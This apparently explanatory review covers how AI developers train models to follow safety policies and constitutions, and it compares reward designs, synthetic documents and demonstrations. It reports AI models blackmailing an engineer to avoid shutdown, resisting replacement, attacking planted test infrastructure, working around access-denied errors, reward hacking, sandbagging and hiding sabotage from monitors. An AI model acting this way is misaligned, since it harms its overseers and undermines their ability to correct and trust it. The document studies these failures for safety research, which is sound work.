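The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and an intermediate value for a borderline case. The helpfulness score $h_i$ can be high either because the response does what the user asked or because it supports the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

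The following cases use illustrative scores.

| Request | Response | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does my car alarm go off at night? | Full answer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| | Refusal with safety advice | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| How do thieves get past car alarms? | Working instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| | General overview and ways to protect a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
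| Help me break into my neighbor's car. | Working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| | Refusal with an explanation and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

For the harmless question, every response is safe, so the reward depends only on helpfulness and the model learns to answer. In the second case, the general overview earns the highest reward because giving instructions would lose more in safety than it would gain in helpfulness. In the third case, any instructions earn no reward, and the best response is a refusal that still offers the user some help.

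Multiplying the scores matters most in the third case, because a response with a safety score of zero earns zero however helpful it is. If OpenAI had averaged the two scores, instructions for breaking into the neighbor's car would have earned 0.50, nearly as much as the 0.55 for a bare refusal.

The product doesn't fully rule out violations, however. Take the question about how thieves get past car alarms, and suppose a more detailed answer has a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.8. It earns 0.80, which beats the fully compliant overview at 0.70. In general, moving from response 1 to a less safe response 2 pays whenever

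$$\frac{h_2}{h_1} > \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy. The reward approximates this aim only if the safety model lowers its score sharply for small violations. Otherwise, the model being trained can learn to trade a little safety for a lot of helpfulness.

The product also gives a reason for the supervised stage. If all the sampled answers to a request are severe violations, they all earn zero and RL has nothing to reinforce, as with a mathematics problem the model never solves. Demonstrations of the three modes make it more likely that at least one sample is both safe and useful.

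### What the matched experiment can show

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions by comparing two models similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. The models had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. Two-thirds of the prompts were about illicit behavior.

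A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and *dual-use*, where the user's purpose could be legitimate or harmful. It marked each answer as safe or unsafe under the policy, and rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. It scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

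The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal that teaches the user something about safety scores 2, and a response with good alternatives can score 3. Safe-completion training teaches models to add this safety information and these alternatives. The gain shows that the model learned to refuse more usefully, which is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the model found many more ways to safely help people with harmful aims.

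The experiment also can't show how much RL contributed, because the two models had different demonstrations as well as different rewards. Most of the improvement might come from training on the three response modes or from the product reward. To separate these effects, OpenAI would need two more models, one with the new demonstrations and the old reward, and one with the old demonstrations and the new reward. The change in policy on illicit behavior adds another uncertainty, because Yuan and colleagues don't specify which version the refusal model learned.

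Human reviewers provided a more independent check. OpenAI gave them 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behavior, along with both models' answers to each, but did not show them its policy. Three to five people compared each pair of answers.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

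The reviewers' preference for the safe-completion model suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on a model grading answers by OpenAI's own rules. They also rated a third fewer of its answers as clearly unsafe. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 went the same way but is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 is more capable and was trained on different data.

When the safe-completion models broke the policy, the harm was usually less severe. OpenAI tested this with 620 prompts related to biological risks, using a grader that was not given the policy. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The one setback in the matched experiment was that the safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

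### Rules in the model and rules in the prompt

OpenAI still describes its safety training in similar terms. Its o1 system card attributed the model's ability to reason about safety policies to deliberative alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both attribute the models' ability to follow the company's policies to reasoning learned through RL. That description is too general to confirm that OpenAI still uses every step of the 2024 pipeline. Safe completion is now the main measure in OpenAI's tests of harmful requests, and it covers actions as well as answers.

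The training has also become broader. For Astra, OpenAI used a large and varied set of examples to teach the *Model Spec*, its general document on model behavior, and how to apply its principles in real situations. It wanted the model to develop judgment that carries over to new situations, a more ambitious goal than recalling a content policy. OpenAI acknowledged in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

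OpenAI keeps some rules in the prompt instead of training them into the model. When a model operates a computer, for example, the prompt includes a *confirmation policy* that lists the actions that need the user's approval. OpenAI can change this policy quickly if a problem appears, and outside developers can adapt it to their own products. Changing a rule that exists only in the model's parameters would require more training.

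OpenAI's tests of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, show how much the written policy helps. The models worked in simulated workplace software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes more likely. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in an outcome the user hadn't authorized.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
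|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra, which did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Astra seems to have learned most of this caution during training, as one would hope if a model can learn rules that would otherwise have to be in its prompt. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training between Sol and Astra, so the improvement can't be credited to deliberative alignment. The rule in the prompt still helped Astra noticeably with purchases and other transactions.

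### Knowing the rules and following them as intended

The main objection to the method comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, he considers the method good work for getting a model to follow a content policy and resist manipulation, but he worries that OpenAI might depend on it to align much more capable models.

According to Mowshowitz, deliberative alignment helps a model know and obey its rules, but does nothing to ensure that the model follows them in the intended spirit or that they are the right rules. For example, it would rule out deception only to the extent that deception contradicts the specification.

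Written rules also leave gaps. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked what a model should do if an action has a small chance of breaking a major rule and the only alternative will almost certainly break a minor one. Either the specification would have to settle every such conflict in advance, or the model would have to use its own judgment. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) warns that safety principles written only as code-like rules can make a model too strict or brittle.

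Mowshowitz also objects to how closed the training loop is. OpenAI's models write the demonstrations, filter them and reward the answers, with no human feedback until the evaluation after training. Any mistake in the starting model or the setup can become entrenched.

Suppose the starting model misreads a rule in 10% of its demonstrations. An independent judge that catches 80% of these errors, and approves everything else, would leave the misreading in about 2% of the examples. A judge that misreads the rule in the same way would leave all the errors in. In RL, it would reward the model for applying the rule wrongly, so the error could become more common than it was in the demonstrations. Giving both models the same specification doesn't prevent this, because the error lies in how they interpret it.

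Guan and colleagues expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing, but argue in reply that learning to train models to follow the current ones precisely is good preparation for situations where the stakes are much higher. This answers part of the complaint about badly chosen rules, since a developer who can train a model to follow any specification can also correct a bad one. It is a weaker answer to the worry that models will follow rules in the wrong spirit.

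Human evaluation partly protects against errors that the models share. Reviewers in the safe-completion experiment preferred the model trained on the policy, even though they had not seen the policy themselves. Mowshowitz accepts that such checks have value but expects them to catch mostly problems existing methods already catch. Reviewers can recognize a dangerous answer about explosives more easily than they can tell that a model is behaving well only because the prompt looks like a test.

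Later work by OpenAI gives some evidence that good behavior can spread beyond the cases in training. *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer* (The Decoder, 2026) describes an experiment that supplemented the usual RL data with a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. The experiment trained general traits rather than reasoning about a specific policy, so it supports OpenAI's wider hopes for RL more than deliberative alignment itself.

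The tests of Sol and Astra come closer to testing Mowshowitz's distinction. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in the test infrastructure. Nothing explicitly prohibited the shortcut, but a model that understood its task should have left it alone. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted infrastructure in 55.4% of the runs, while Astra never did.

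Sol's result supports the objection. OpenAI had trained Sol, too, to reason about its policies, yet in more than half of these deliberately difficult runs Sol did something its developers plainly didn't want. Astra's result shows that training can fix such a problem, at least in this setting. OpenAI had not trained Astra on similar traps, though it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

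Astra did less well when the restriction was explicit but the stakes were low. In simulated office work, OpenAI tested how models responded to barriers such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI cautions that passing particular tests doesn't establish that a model will respect every limit elsewhere. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and rejects broad claims about a model's alignment that rest on failure rates in everyday tasks.

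Guan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that more capable models might develop goals their developers didn't intend. They proposed, among other safeguards, monitoring chains of thought for deception. This fits well with deliberative alignment, which trains models to set out their reasoning about the rules before they answer.

That safeguard has since become weaker. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. These tests measured what Astra can do when told to, and in OpenAI's other evaluations it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But as a model gets better at controlling its chain of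 thought, a correct citation of the rules becomes weaker evidence of why it gave its answer.

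## Anthropic's constitution training: documents teach the principles before demonstrations and reward

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic now trains its Claude models first on documents about the principles they should follow, then on demonstrations, and then with RL. Deliberative alignment relies on demonstrations to teach a model written rules, but Anthropic concluded from its own failures that demonstrations teach principles poorly, and that a model should know the principles before it sees them applied. The principles come from Claude's constitution, a text on how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. It is much more detailed than the short list Anthropic used for Constitutional AI in 2022.

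### A failure that chat training didn't reach

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working as an agent chooses to do harm to protect itself or its goals. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds messages about the engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research.

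After considering whether its own rewards had accidentally encouraged this tendency, Anthropic now thinks it came mostly from pretraining and that later training failed to remove it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat without tools, so it barely covered situations in which a model acts on its own. When the team ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon leveled off.

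In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model in an unfamiliar situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually go. Developers can cover more situations in training but can never cover them all, so Anthropic also tried to change what the model expects of an AI in general.

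### Documents, reasoned answers and varied environments

Training starts with *synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF). Claude writes a large body of text that resembles pretraining data, and Anthropic trains a pretrained model to predict it. Unlike SFT demonstrations, these documents have no prompt to mask or assistant answer to imitate, so they can describe Claude in the third person or follow a line of thought for pages without a user interrupting.

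To keep the documents varied, Claude first lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It splits these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress, and drafts documents for each with the constitution in context. A new instance of Claude then rewrites every draft to fit the constitution better, and a final pass scores the results and discards weak ones. Claude is instructed to make some documents neutral or critical about the constitution, and not to invent facts about the wider world. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

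The corpus also includes fiction about AIs that behave well. A narrator can explain why a character acts as it does, which a record of the action alone would leave out. In one set of about 12,000 stories, the characters set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misaligned behavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of them targeted blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

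The next stage is SFT on conversations in which Claude gives carefully reasoned answers to hard questions. RL comes after that. Most of Anthropic's existing RL environments consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt, so Anthropic broadened them by adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, without changing the user's message. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved somewhat faster on the misalignment tests, which suggests that its good behavior had partly depended on the prompt looking like a plain chat.

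### Correct conduct without the reasons

The team's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misaligned behavior across three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The three scenarios tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The starting rate was 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated many scenarios similar to the tests, had the model respond, and used a judge to keep about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. SFT on these responses lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting responses with another judge, the preference model from Anthropic's RL, worked even worse. The researchers suspect that this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations.

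They then used context distillation, as OpenAI had, adding instructions to the system prompt only while the model wrote its responses. The best version of these instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The new responses discussed the ethical problem, whereas many earlier ones had just continued the task. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%. The model made the right choice in both datasets, so the improvement came from what it wrote while reaching that choice.

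The most efficient dataset, which Anthropic calls "difficult advice," placed the user rather than the AI in the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to loosen a rule that requires human approval for automated defenses. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

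| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size, even though the advice contained no scenarios in which the AI itself was tempted. Most of this result came from a step in which Claude compared the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote its draft answer to fit that section better. Without that rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases. The drafts were also advice about ethical problems, so the model seems to have learned little from advice in itself, and the quality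 of the answers, measured against the constitution, mattered far more.

The model trained on advice also did better overall than those trained on the honeypot-like scenarios on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them, so a low rate of misbehavior on a test is weaker evidence of good behavior when the training data resembled the test.

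The reasoning in all these responses appears in the answer the user reads. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the model's separate chain of thought, whereas deliberative alignment trains directly on the chain of thought.

Nearly all of the improvement in the table came from better SFT data, so these results do not count against SFT. Kutasov and colleagues chose SFT for most experiments because it let them test many versions of a dataset quickly. They add that they have used the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, and seen similar effects. They give no figures for the RL runs, but the similar effects suggest that the choice of situations and the standard for a good answer matter more than whether the model learns by imitation or reward.

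### Documents and chat as carriers of knowledge

To compare the two formats fairly, the researchers converted their documents into conversations. Claude wrote a user question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document served as the answer. The researchers then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations.

Models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up fewer claims about it, regardless of the documents' style. On open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behavior, documents had only a slight advantage. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining trains the model to absorb facts from documents, while chat data mainly affects how it uses those facts. Conversations full of unfamiliar claims could also teach the model that the assistant makes things up. The researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand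 the difference.

Earlier research gives some reason to expect documents to work. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The model applied this belief when writing software for an oven and defended it through a four-turn debate with another model. When the researchers only stated the false fact in the prompt, the model often gave it up when challenged. But beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were fragile even after training on documents. Most of a constitution should be easier to teach, since it describes a particular AI and contradicts little that the model has already learned.

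A model can know the constitution without acting on it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence that the models had partly internalized it. However, the models had trained on different amounts and mixes of documents, which could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

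Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended character and on conversations that demonstrated it. The documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits, but early versions named them without reliably showing them in conversation. SFT on the conversations improved results on all four behavioral tests, while the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from SFT. Google's team also spent many weeks on document training that failed or badly damaged the model's other abilities.

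Documents can change a model's behavior considerably at a large scale. Anthropic's best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, with only generic chat training afterward. The rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. In the advice experiment, 3 million tokens of good demonstrations achieved so much that documents look like an inefficient substitute for them. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the advice experiment used a different starting model and broader tests. Anthropic uses both documents and demonstrations and finds that their benefits are additive.

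### Whether the early lead survives RL

Early training is of little use if RL later erases its effects. To test whether RL does this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and gave each the same RL.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agent tasks |
| 2 | Yes | Same as version 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality answers on avoiding harm |
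| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

Comparing versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents, and comparing version 2 with the last two shows what better demonstrations add. Anthropic reports that the models that were better aligned before RL stayed better aligned throughout it. They misbehaved less and did more that the evaluators found admirable.

The RL environments favored this result, though, because they targeted harmlessness and so pushed every version in the direction of its earlier training. The test is harder when a model goes on to train mainly on mathematics, code and agent tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such a test. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, and another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly.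 Both then went through SFT and RL for reasoning, with verifiers but no safety training.

The expected difference remained on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but it mostly disappeared in realistic conversations. On agent tasks, neither model differed significantly on average from one trained without such documents. The documents were fictional scenarios not based on a specification, and they were not followed by demonstrations of good conduct. The result is therefore not a test of Anthropic's full sequence, but it is a strong reason to doubt that the effects of documents alone will last through reasoning training.

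RL can also reward behavior the constitution forbids. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rebuilt all three stages on the open model gpt-oss-20b: training on documents, SFT on answers written with reference to a constitution, and 60 steps of RL in which a Claude judge checked answers against the constitution. They then ran a second round of RL that rewarded the model for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems.

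After 60 steps of this, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models with constitution training were at 60% by then and matched the original by step 120. When training also continued to reward constitutional behavior on some of the other prompts, their rate rose more slowly, reaching 65% at step 120. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm was delayed about as long, so the delay didn't depend on having that rule.

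Some of the training did survive. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models learned to cheat there despite a rule against it. But on written tasks unlike the programming ones, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same RL. Constitution training seems to last best where later rewards don't directly oppose it. Khursheed and colleagues tested only one small model, and their constitution training had not reduced its agentic misalignment even before RL, so their version may be weaker than Anthropic's.

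Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward it. Good test results also do not rule out serious failures in use. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the original blackmail test when Anthropic published its results in May 2026. Khursheed and colleagues cite a later incident in which a Claude model argued that the real computer systems it was attacking were simulated, then kept attacking them. They suggest that conflicting rewards could be one cause of such behavior.

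### Model spec midtraining: the same demonstrations, different values

Any set of demonstrations fits more than one principle. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested in *Model Spec Midtraining* whether documents can determine which principle a model learns. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and they used it to train models on documents that discuss a specification and the reasons behind it.

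In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheeses, one because the cheeses were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. The first model favored affordable options when asked about art, transportation or fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the conversations were the same, the difference came from the documents.

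A rough analogy with Bayes' rule explains the idea. Let $A$ and $B$ be two values that might lie behind the demonstrations $D$. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both values predict the demonstrations equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and the outcome depends on the model's prior, which the documents change.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their specification explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, but the tests put the model in charge of a company's email. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

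| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for comparison | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with chains of thought about the specification | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a similar result. On Qwen3-32B, SFT with chains of thought did as well once it had enough data, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. The middle row imitates only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so the comparison can't show that documents beat OpenAI's full method.

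The researchers also compared three specifications with the same five rules: one with the rules alone, one that explained the values behind them, and one that added detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both improved behavior, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons, either before or after their opposing RL, but the reasons they used were less substantial. One constitution told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and another derived them from American interests.

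### Conflicting data and old associations

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that documents praising American culture may make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, they measured how strongly each model expressed a value $T$ with and without the documents, and with and without the conversations:

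$$\big[T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{conversations}}\big] - \big[T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big]$$

A positive result means the documents had more effect when the cheese conversations followed, as the theory predicts. Across two values and six models, seven of the twelve results were positive beyond chance, one of them only marginally. Llama, the model from the original experiment, showed the effect for American values but not for affordability. The agentic results held up better. Baines and colleagues measured a misalignment rate on Qwen2.5-32B of 6% with documents and 44% without.

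The benefit was sensitive to bad data. When 2% of the fine-tuning responses contradicted the specification, the rate rose to 31% with documents and 65% without. When 20% did, the model trained on documents was as misaligned as an ordinary instruction-tuned one.

A fictional task made this weakness clearer. Models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and 8,192 demonstrations that fit both motives, a model followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew, the figure dropped to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

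The analogy with Bayes' rule makes the reversal less surprising. If each of the 164 examples were only twice as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, together they would favor profit by a factor of $2^{164}$, far more than any plausible prior could offset. Documents can determine how a model generalizes when the demonstrations fit several explanations, but they have much less influence when the demonstrations clearly favor one.

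In one version of the task, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% on one model and from 26% to 37% on another. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without worked examples. Developers can therefore expect documents to help in situations that demonstrations don't cover, but not to make behavior reliable there.

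The fine-tuning method also mattered. On a third model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed by RL without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the model sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, using public methods, and expect that leading developers have better ones.

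What a model learned in pretraining can also weaken the effect of documents. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied models that learn to cheat on programming tests during RL and then misbehave in unrelated ways. Hoping to stop the misbehavior from spreading, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens that presented such cheating as acceptable and useful to developers. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate, but after RL it was more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

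In a second experiment, the documents linked cheating to consequentialist ethics, a connection the original model did not make. This time, the model that learned to cheat during RL also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions, as the documents had described. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations more easily than they can break old ones. However, Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail even though they also had to counter an old association, between AI characters and treachery. It is still unknown why some associations are easier to shift than others.

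## Do the demonstrations have to contain the written rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a model learn the text of its rules before RL begins. A short argument suggests that developers have no choice:

1. RL strengthens only responses that the model already samples.
2. A pretrained model has never seen a developer's private rules, so it won't sample reasoning that cites them.
3. To follow the rules reliably, a model has to reason from them.
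4. Demonstrations must therefore teach the model to cite the rules before RL can improve how it applies them.

A model that assigns a probability of 0.2 to each token of a ten-token policy phrase would write the phrase about once in ten million samples, so RL won't discover the wording.

The third premise is weaker, because RL can produce the right conduct even if the demonstrations don't contain the written rules. In deliberative alignment, the judge is given the rules and can score an answer without considering the reasoning that led to it. If 30% of the model's answers happen to comply, 99.7% of groups of sixteen answers contain at least one compliant answer for the judge to reward.

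How often a model complies by chance depends on the rule. Some rules only require the model to choose between things it already does, such as refusing, giving a general overview or giving full instructions. A judge's scores can teach these rules. Other rules require specific content, such as referring users to a particular office by name. The model would almost never write that name by chance, so it has to get it from a demonstration, a document or its prompt.

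Like labeled examples, scores leave the reason for a rule unclear. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about how well the model will handle new cases than as a claim about what RL can do at all. Even where the text of the rules matters, it can come from documents instead of demonstrations, as it does at Anthropic.

### Safety norms the model already knows

The second premise is true of private rules but not of common safety norms, which appear throughout the pretraining data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, trained models to reason about safety using RL alone, with no safety demonstrations and no policy. They labeled each training prompt as harmful or harmless and gave this reward:

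$$R = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmless} \end{cases}$$

Here $V_f$ is 1 if the response has the required format, $V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each part. On harmless prompts, a reward model added a bonus for answers that were more helpful than average. The team reports that fewer than 200 RL steps made the models better at refusing harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

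The prompt partly replaced demonstrations. It instructed the models to assess the safety of the question first and showed them how to word a refusal, which the team says raised the initial rate of correct responses. But the prompt contained no safety rules, so the models must have relied on what they had already learned. They only had to choose between answering and refusing, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL could teach an unusual policy.

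Some developers use a supervised start to bring out this existing knowledge. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes light SFT on four DeepSeek-R1 responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts. The aim was to teach the reasoning format and get the model to recall ethical guidelines from pretraining. The responses didn't have to be fully safe, as long as they contained useful ways of reasoning for RL to strengthen.

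### The same specification through SFT or through a judge

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model has to learn to cite the written rules. It starts with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open reasoning model that was already post-trained, and a specification covering safety, ethics and helpfulness. Qwen wrote 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas and criteria for grading the responses to each.

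For the SFT version, the researchers used context distillation, as OpenAI had. They sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and trained the model on the best one that fully complied with the specification. For the RL version, they started from the same model and used no demonstrations. Another copy of the model acted as judge and scored only the answers, using the grading criteria and the specification.

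| Measure | Starting model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agent tasks (score for completion) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Unethical actions by an agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Pursuit of power-seeking goals | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

The SFT model cited particular sections of the specification in its reasoning, while the RL model reasoned about the ethical problem directly. Yet RL achieved 93% of SFT's reduction in unethical agent actions and 75% of its reduction in power-seeking, so most of the improvement didn't require citing the specification. SFT's remaining advantage might come from the citations or from the difference in training method.

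Turning off the chain of thought raised the rate of unethical actions from 3.8% to 38.4% for the SFT model and from 9.0% to 32.5% for the RL model, but only from 79.1% to 84.0% for the starting model. So both trained models had learned to make better use of their reasoning, even though only one had learned to cite the specification.

The text still contributed something, since training reduced misalignment less when the researchers generated responses from only the specification's section titles than when they used the full version. A version with detailed subrules worked about as well as one that explained the underlying values. But all these versions expressed fairly ordinary ethical principles, most of which Qwen could have learned before this training.

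### STAR-1: how much came from the rules?

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a small public dataset modeled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 answered each request with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then scored the responses for safety, sound reasoning and use of the right rules. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team reduced these to 1,000, keeping topics and sources balanced.

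The team used this dataset for SFT on five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from R1's output. Across four benchmarks, the share of safe responses rose by an average of 40.0 percentage points. Accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell by an average of 1.1 points. The smallest model's safety score rose most, from 35.8% to 90.3%, while the largest model's rose from 68.4% to 96.1%.

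Wang and colleagues credit much of this to reasoning that cites the policies. They compared STAR-1 with 1,000 examples from SafeChain, a dataset whose safety reasoning doesn't cite policies. On two models, STAR-1 led by an average of 25.2 points. But when they used STAR-1 examples with lower GPT-4o scores, the lead fell to 13.4 points, so strict filtering accounts for nearly half of it. The rest could come from the policies or from other differences between the datasets, such as the requests they contain.

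Filtering may work partly by making the model recall the rules more consistently. The forum commenter williawa, who has run similar experiments, found that unfiltered reasoning mentioned the relevant parts of a specification 80% to 90% of the time, and that a model trained on this reasoning did the same in familiar settings. In conversations longer than those in training, williawa estimates that the rate might fall to 50% without filtering but stay near 90% with it. These informal figures measure how often a model mentions the rules, which may differ from how often it follows them.

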